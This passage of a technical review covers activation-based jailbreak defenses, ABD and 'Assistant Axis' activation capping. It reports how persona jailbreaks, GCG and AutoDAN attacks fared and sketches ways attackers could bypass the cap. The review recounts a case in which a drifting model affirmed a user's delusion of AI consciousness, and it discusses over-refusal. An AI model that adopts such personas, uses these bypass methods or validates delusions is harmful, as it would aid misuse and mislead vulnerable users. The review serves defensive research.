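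On two other models, AutoDAN was again harder to stop than GCG. ABD raised the share of AutoDAN prompts blocked from 14% to 74% in Vicuna-13B and from 14% to 36% in Qwen-1.5-0.5B. For GCG on the Qwen model, the paper gives the share blocked with ABD as 98.74% in one place and 89.74% in another. The lower figure is probably right, because most of the other results in that comparison correspond to whole numbers out of 117 prompts, and of the two figures only 89.74% does (105 of 117).

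"Blocked" again means only that the answer contains a phrase from the list of refusals. The list includes "As an", so an answer that begins "As an expert" and goes on to give harmful instructions counts as blocked. Judging the answers by their content could change the results in either direction.

### Answer quality and running time

To measure the effect on ordinary use, Gao and colleagues gave Vicuna-7B the 1,000 varied instructions in Just-Eval. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. The table compares ABD with two of the other defenses they tested:

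| Defense | Average share of the four attacks blocked | Just-Eval average | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 3.279 | 2.291 |
| ABD | 69.5% | 3.332 | 2.302 |
| SafeDecoding | 92.5% | 3.245 | 2.239 |
| Intention Analysis | 100% | 2.686 | 4.284 |

ABD adds about 0.5% to the running time and does not lower the average score. The clarity score fell by 0.01 points, and the other four rose slightly. Intention Analysis, which asks the model to identify the purpose of a request before answering, blocked every attack but made answers slower and worse. SafeDecoding, which uses a specially tuned copy of the model to make refusals more likely, blocked far more attacks than ABD with almost the same answer quality. ABD's advantage over SafeDecoding is that it needs no second model.

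These scores provide little evidence about performance on harder tasks, because answers were limited to 128 tokens, too short for most programs or long mathematical solutions. ABD could also make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about a drug's health effects, but the test does not focus on such requests.

### Strength of the evidence

ABD was most effective against attacks like the one used to tune it. Gao and colleagues tuned it on GCG-Universal, which searches for one string of tokens that works on many requests. The main test included GCG, which uses the same kind of search to find a new string for each request and produces similar prompts. AutoDAN's readable prompts are quite different, and ABD let most of them through on Vicuna-7B. Tuning on several kinds of attack might help, but the team did not test this.

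ABD also depends on the model's existing safety training, because at best it restores a refusal that the jailbreak has suppressed. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is why it worked better on Llama-2 than on Vicuna-7B, which had no additional safety training. For the same reason, it is a poor remedy for a model whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters. Each test used a single prompt, so the results do not cover attackers who build up to a harmful request over a conversation. Gao and colleagues suggest extending ABD by calculating μ from earlier parts of the conversation, or by tightening the limits when a harmful topic appears, but have not tested either idea.

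None of the tests used an adaptive attack. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), *Revisiting JBShield* and *CounterSteer* (2026) all report that attackers have evaded other activation-based defenses by optimizing prompts against them. ABD's formula is smooth and simple, so an attacker with the weights could include it when calculating gradients. If the gradients became too small, the attacker could approximate the formula with a straight line, as with a clamp.

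### Similar methods and training-based alternatives

Later studies have mostly tested other methods, and none of those covered here repeats the ABD experiments. Most of the alternatives steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations, such as one associated with refusal. Like activation capping, steering changes activations along a few chosen directions, while ABD limits each activation value separately. *TERM* (2026) compares its own method with five steering defenses, but not with ABD. Some steering defenses check the prompt first and act only if it seems harmful. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares steering with and without such a check, and counts how often each defense reacts to harmless prompts or adds unnecessary warnings. The ABD study does not include these measurements.

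Kadali and Papalexakis tried skipping layers instead of limiting their activations. A classifier uses each layer's activations to estimate how likely the prompt is to be a jailbreak, and the model skips layers where the estimate exceeds 70%. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. However, the model had already lost its safety training, and they counted incoherent answers to jailbreaks as successes. The results therefore show that disrupting the right layers can spoil a harmful answer, but not that it restores refusals. They did not test the method against GCG or PAIR.

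Training the model to respond differently is another option. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, also describe a boundary between harmful and safe activations, but they create it by changing the weights. Training has three goals:

- Harmful requests and answers should produce vectors at right angles to their original ones, so that the model no longer processes them in the same way.
- Safe answers and existing refusals should keep their original vectors.
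- The vectors for refusals should be at right angles to those for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

The third goal addresses a common side effect of safety training, which is that models refuse harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues compared X-Boundary with circuit breaking, an earlier method without this goal, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation, from 58.5% to 16.5%. With circuit breaking, the model wrongly refused an average of 34.8% of harmless prompts across four tests, compared with 14.8% for X-Boundary and 9.4% for the original model. Scores in general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than half a point.

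X-Boundary also made ActorAttack less successful against a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the attack still worked 34% of the time, down from 83.5%. *RepBend*, a comparison method in *ASGuard* (2025), similarly trains a model to move its activations toward safe patterns and away from unsafe ones.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) provides better evidence that a defense can work against adaptive attackers. Its method trains a model to produce similar activations for a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. Like ABD, the method tries to make the model process a disguised request as it would the plain one, but it learns the correction from examples instead of applying one formula to every activation. On most of the five reasoning models tested, it blocked nearly all attacks, including adaptive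 ones.

The studies used different models and attacks, so the defenses cannot be ranked directly from their results. Training requires access to the weights, suitable examples and new testing, while an operator can add ABD to an existing model once the search has found its settings.

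## Limiting one direction to resist persona jailbreaks

In a persona jailbreak, a user asks a language model to play a character, such as a hacker or an extremist, who would help with a harmful request. Activation capping is meant to keep the model close to its usual character, the helpful assistant. Unlike ABD, it limits activations along only one direction in the residual stream. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues introduced it in *The Assistant Axis*, which came out in January 2026 and appeared at ICML later that year.

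### Finding the Assistant's direction

The team worked with three models whose weights are public: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each layer of each model, they found the direction like this:

1. Ask the model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role has five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) and 240 questions, which gives 1,200 answers per role.
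2. Have another language model judge whether each answer is fully in character, partly in character or not at all.
3. For each role, average the residual stream over all the tokens of the answers that are fully in character.
4. Compute the same average for answers to the same questions in the model's default role, which the team calls the Assistant.
5. Subtract the average over all the roles from the default average.

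The result is the Assistant Axis. In a toy model with two activations, suppose the default average is (5, 2.5) and the average over the roles is (2, −1.5). The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

The position of an activation vector h along the axis v is its projection, ⟨h, v⟩, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The default average projects to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 and the average role projects to 0, so a higher projection means the model is behaving more like the Assistant.

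Any two averages differ, so the calculation alone doesn't prove that the direction is important. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role vectors vary most, without using the default answers. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other. The default Assistant lay within 3% of the end of the range along this direction. Along the next nine directions, ranked by variation, it was at least 27% of the range away from either end.

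Other researchers have reproduced the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it again from Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two of their own runs had a similarity of 0.969 with each other. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis in the opposite direction to study which internal features move a model toward other personas.

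### What capping does to an activation

Activation capping changes the residual stream h at a layer by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the cap and v has length 1. Take the toy axis, a cap of 5 and an activation vector h = (2, 1). Its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is 3 below the cap. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v, or (1.8, 2.4). The new vector is (3.8, 3.4), and its projection is exactly 5. If the projection had been 7, the minimum would have been 0 and the rule would have changed nothing.

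Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on the component along the axis, so it stops the model from moving too far from the Assistant but doesn't limit movement toward it. It also doesn't change the components at right angles to the axis. In the toy model, the only such direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and the component along it is −1 both before and after capping. The default average has a component of −2.5 there, so the capped vector still differs from it. A real residual stream has thousands of these other directions, which the cap doesn't constrain.

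The simpler alternative is constant steering, which adds the same multiple of v to every activation vector whether or not it needs correcting. This table compares a constant push of 3 with a cap of 5:

| Projection before | After constant steering | After capping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4.8 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 |

Both methods correct the first vector equally, but steering also pushes the other two, well past the Assistant's average of 5.

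Steering is still useful for testing whether the axis affects behavior. Without steering, Qwen answered that it was Qwen when asked to act as a debugger and give its name. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the Assistant sharply reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, mostly because the models redirected the question to something harmless. Some of the redirected answers were strange. When the steered Qwen was asked, in the role of a human trafficker, how to choose victims, it gave bland advice on recruiting staff that still mentioned identifying "individuals who may be vulnerable".

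Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research, says the method caps activations because constant steering risks harming the model's capabilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats that risk as a trade-off, in which the engineer looks for the largest change in behavior that keeps capability loss within a set limit. How strongly a model can be steered without damage depends on the behavior, the direction and the layer, so a strength that is safe for one model may damage another.

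Capping is one of several methods that act only under certain conditions. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes two others: Conditional Activation Steering, which uses a gate to turn steering on or off, and the adaptive form of Angular Steering, which rotates an activation vector only if it already points partly toward the target direction. Capping also makes a larger correction the further the vector has moved.

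### A cap near the Assistant's average

To choose τ, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recorded the projections of 912,000 responses for each model and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving capabilities.

Going by the numbers of prompts in the paper, more than 99% of these responses came from instructions to play a role or to show or avoid a character trait, so they are a poor sample of ordinary use. The percentile is also easy to misread. The team notes that the average Assistant response is at about the 25th percentile and calls the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the 25th. But the Assistant is near the top of the axis, where percentiles would normally be high. Both remarks make sense if the team counted percentiles down from the Assistant's end. About three quarters of the recorded responses would then fall below the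 25th-percentile cap, and capping would raise them.

Whichever end they counted from, a cap at the Assistant's average affects more than extreme values. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, about half of them lie below it. By comparison, Ranger's bounds almost never acted on ordinary images. Anthropic's description of capping as a "light-touch intervention" that acts only when activations leave the normal range fits the rule itself, but this choice of cap puts much of the normal range below the floor. The changes to ordinary answers may still be small, as with the projection of 4.8 in the table.

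Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. One likely reason is that every later layer adds to the residual stream and can lower the projection again.

### Results on jailbreaks and benchmarks

The main test used 1,100 persona jailbreak prompts, covering 44 kinds of harm, from an existing collection. Each paired a system prompt describing a harmful character with a question that character might answer. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

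Without any intervention, 65.3% to 88.5% of the jailbreaks produced harmful answers, depending on the model. The same kinds of question without a persona produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The persona therefore accounts for nearly all of the harm in this test, so the test favors a defense aimed at personas.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, the two models tested. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Even a 60% reduction would only lower harmful-answer rates from between 65.3% and 88.5% to between about 26% and 35%. Someone who can try several personas would probably still find one that works.

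The team measured capabilities with four benchmarks: 541 problems from IFEval (following precise instructions), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (knowledge across many subjects), 1,000 from GSM8k (school mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken a model's social skills. The chosen settings did not reduce overall performance, and some settings slightly improved certain scores. The benchmarks do not cover several kinds of task that clipping can harm, including long documents and complete programs.

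The team compared many settings for the cap and the layers on these same tests and reported the scores of the best one. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for the final measurement. With 1,100 prompts, chance alone would typically move a harmful-answer rate by about 1.5 points, which is too little to explain a reduction of nearly 60%. But chance could hide a loss of a point or two on a benchmark. The settings may also suit this collection of jailbreaks better than others. *How Far Can You Steer?* recommends fixing an intervention before testing it on data that wasn't used to choose it.

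### Drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations

Models can also leave the Assistant's part of the axis when nobody is trying to jailbreak them, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues call persona drift. To study it, they had three other models play human users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about personal problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind of conversation and each pairing of models, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns.

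Projections stayed near the Assistant's usual range in coding conversations and mostly stayed there in writing conversations. They fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, for all three target models and all three simulated users. Just before the lowest projections, the users had typically disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to describe its own experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

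The model's position depended mainly on the latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. A statistical model that used only the text of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but just 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved since the previous turn. This fits another of the team's conversations, in which Qwen played an information broker and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection returned to the Assistant's range without capping. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time.

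In the team's case study on delusions, a simulated user becomes convinced that Qwen is conscious. Qwen hedges at first, but its projection falls as the user keeps pushing. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen replies, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". The researchers then replayed the conversation with capping on, and Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and stopped encouraging the delusion. The replay reused the user's original messages, which were written in reply to the uncapped model. A real person might have reacted differently to the capped answers, by calming down or pushing harder.

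Low projections are only a partial guide to harm. The team put Qwen and the other models into 275 roles, recorded the projection of the first answer, and then asked 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, so capping treats them the same way, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

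Coding sessions may be more prone to drift than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests 23 models from 10 organizations in long sessions where the model works as a coding agent, and finds substantial drift in some, mainly in how they present themselves and their tone. Compressing the conversation history did not reliably undo the drift. A single reminder in the prompt largely restored the intended tone. This is much simpler than changing activations, and it also works on models whose weights are secret. However, on a separate test of whether models followed a required format, the reminder did no better than a placebo text with the same structure.

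### Attacks that leave the axis alone

Many jailbreaks don't rely on a persona. Of the 28 realistic attacks that *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and role-play is one of several techniques among the rest. No published test shows whether capping helps against attacks that don't use a persona, and there is little reason to expect it to help if the model answers in its usual character.

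The success of a persona attack also depends on how the persona is created. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B with a narcissistic persona gave harmful answers to between 8.3% and 41.7% of requests, depending on the method used to induce the persona. The main capping test used only personas created through system prompts.

An attacker who knew about the cap could look for a harmful character that projects above it. Analysts, reviewers and consultants lie near the Assistant's end of the axis, so a calm, professional character might be a good starting point. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that answers near that end were very rarely harmful, which suggests the search could be difficult. But their prompts came from a fixed list, and nobody had tried to get a harmful answer with a high projection.

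An attacker with the weights could also optimize a prompt to change the answer through directions that capping doesn't limit. In the toy model, suppose the model refuses when the component along (−0.8, 0.6) is below 0. A prompt that raises this component from −1 to 1 removes the refusal, however the cap changes the projection onto the axis. Real refusals may depend partly on the axis, and the attacker would then need a larger change along other directions.

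*The Assistant Axis* doesn't report an adaptive attack of either kind. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* ran a suitable test on another defense, using reinforcement learning to train a new attacker from scratch against each defended model. It trained the attacker on 15 harmful behaviors and tested it on others it had not seen. Running the same procedure against a capped model would give a much better estimate of how well capping protects it.

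Research on fine-tuning gives another reason to expect workarounds. Training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests removing persona directions from the activations during such training. This cut broad misbehavior from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task at all, so the benefit may have come from blocking learning in general.

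The same paper describes an earlier attempt that penalized a single trait direction during training. The attempt failed because the model developed the trait through other directions. Fine-tuning a capped model could bypass the cap in the same way.

Capping may also fail on models that misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Manifund's *assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, a proposal for funding to find out why, mentions preliminary experiments in which this seemed likely but gives no results that readers could check.

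### An English cap in other languages

The strongest criticism so far concerns languages other than English. Yoo and colleagues translated the roles and questions with a language model and extracted a separate axis from Qwen 3 32B for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains only a small part of the gap.

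The similarity determines how much an English cap can do in another language. If capping raises the English projection by 3, it raises the Spanish projection by 3 × 0.911, or about 2.7, but the Swahili projection by only about 1.1. The remainder of the push goes in directions that have nothing to do with the Swahili Assistant. (These similarities come from layer 32, below the capped layers, but the pattern held throughout the model.)

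The cap's position causes a second problem. Yoo and colleagues projected the model's default state in each language onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53. The default was above the published method's cap in English but below it in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore change the model's average, well-behaved state in those 30 languages, much as constant steering would. The change would generally be largest in languages with little text on the web, where safety training already tends to work less well.

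Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in these languages, so the effect of capping on its answers is unknown. They did test steering in nine languages, using a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests. Steering strongly toward the Assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. This is good independent evidence that the axis influences persona jailbreaks.

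Using a language's own axis instead of the English one made less difference than the geometry of the axes might suggest. Pushing activations away from the Assistant along the language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by 2.1 points more than pushing along the English axis did. With a strong push toward the Assistant, the two axes gave similar results. An operator might therefore be able to keep the English direction and set a separate cap for each language, though nobody has tested this.

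### Fiction, role-play and practical use

Users often want a model to play a character, whether to write a villain's dialogue or to rehearse a difficult conversation. Requests for a particular literary voice lower the projection, so capping is likely to act on this harmless work too. Anthropic reports that pushing models toward the Assistant makes them more resistant to role-play prompts in general.

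The effect of capping may be milder. In the information broker conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused when the user asked for harmful advice. That is close to what a developer would want. But one conversation doesn't show whether a capped model can write a convincing murderer, and none of the four benchmarks measures fiction or acting. In a fair test, readers would compare stories from capped and uncapped models without knowing which were which.

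Activation capping still appears to be a research method. No developer seems to have announced using it in a product, though Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) lets visitors chat with an ordinary and a capped Llama 3.3 70B side by side. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues call production use an open challenge. They also acknowledge that their models were not the most capable available, that they turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, and that a single linear direction probably can't capture everything about the Assistant. They have apparently not published a reply to the findings on other languages.

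An operator would also need to repeat the capability tests in the software it uses to run the model. In related experiments, benchmark results were consistently 2% to 3% worse after the team switched from Transformers, a common program for running models, to vLLM, a faster one.
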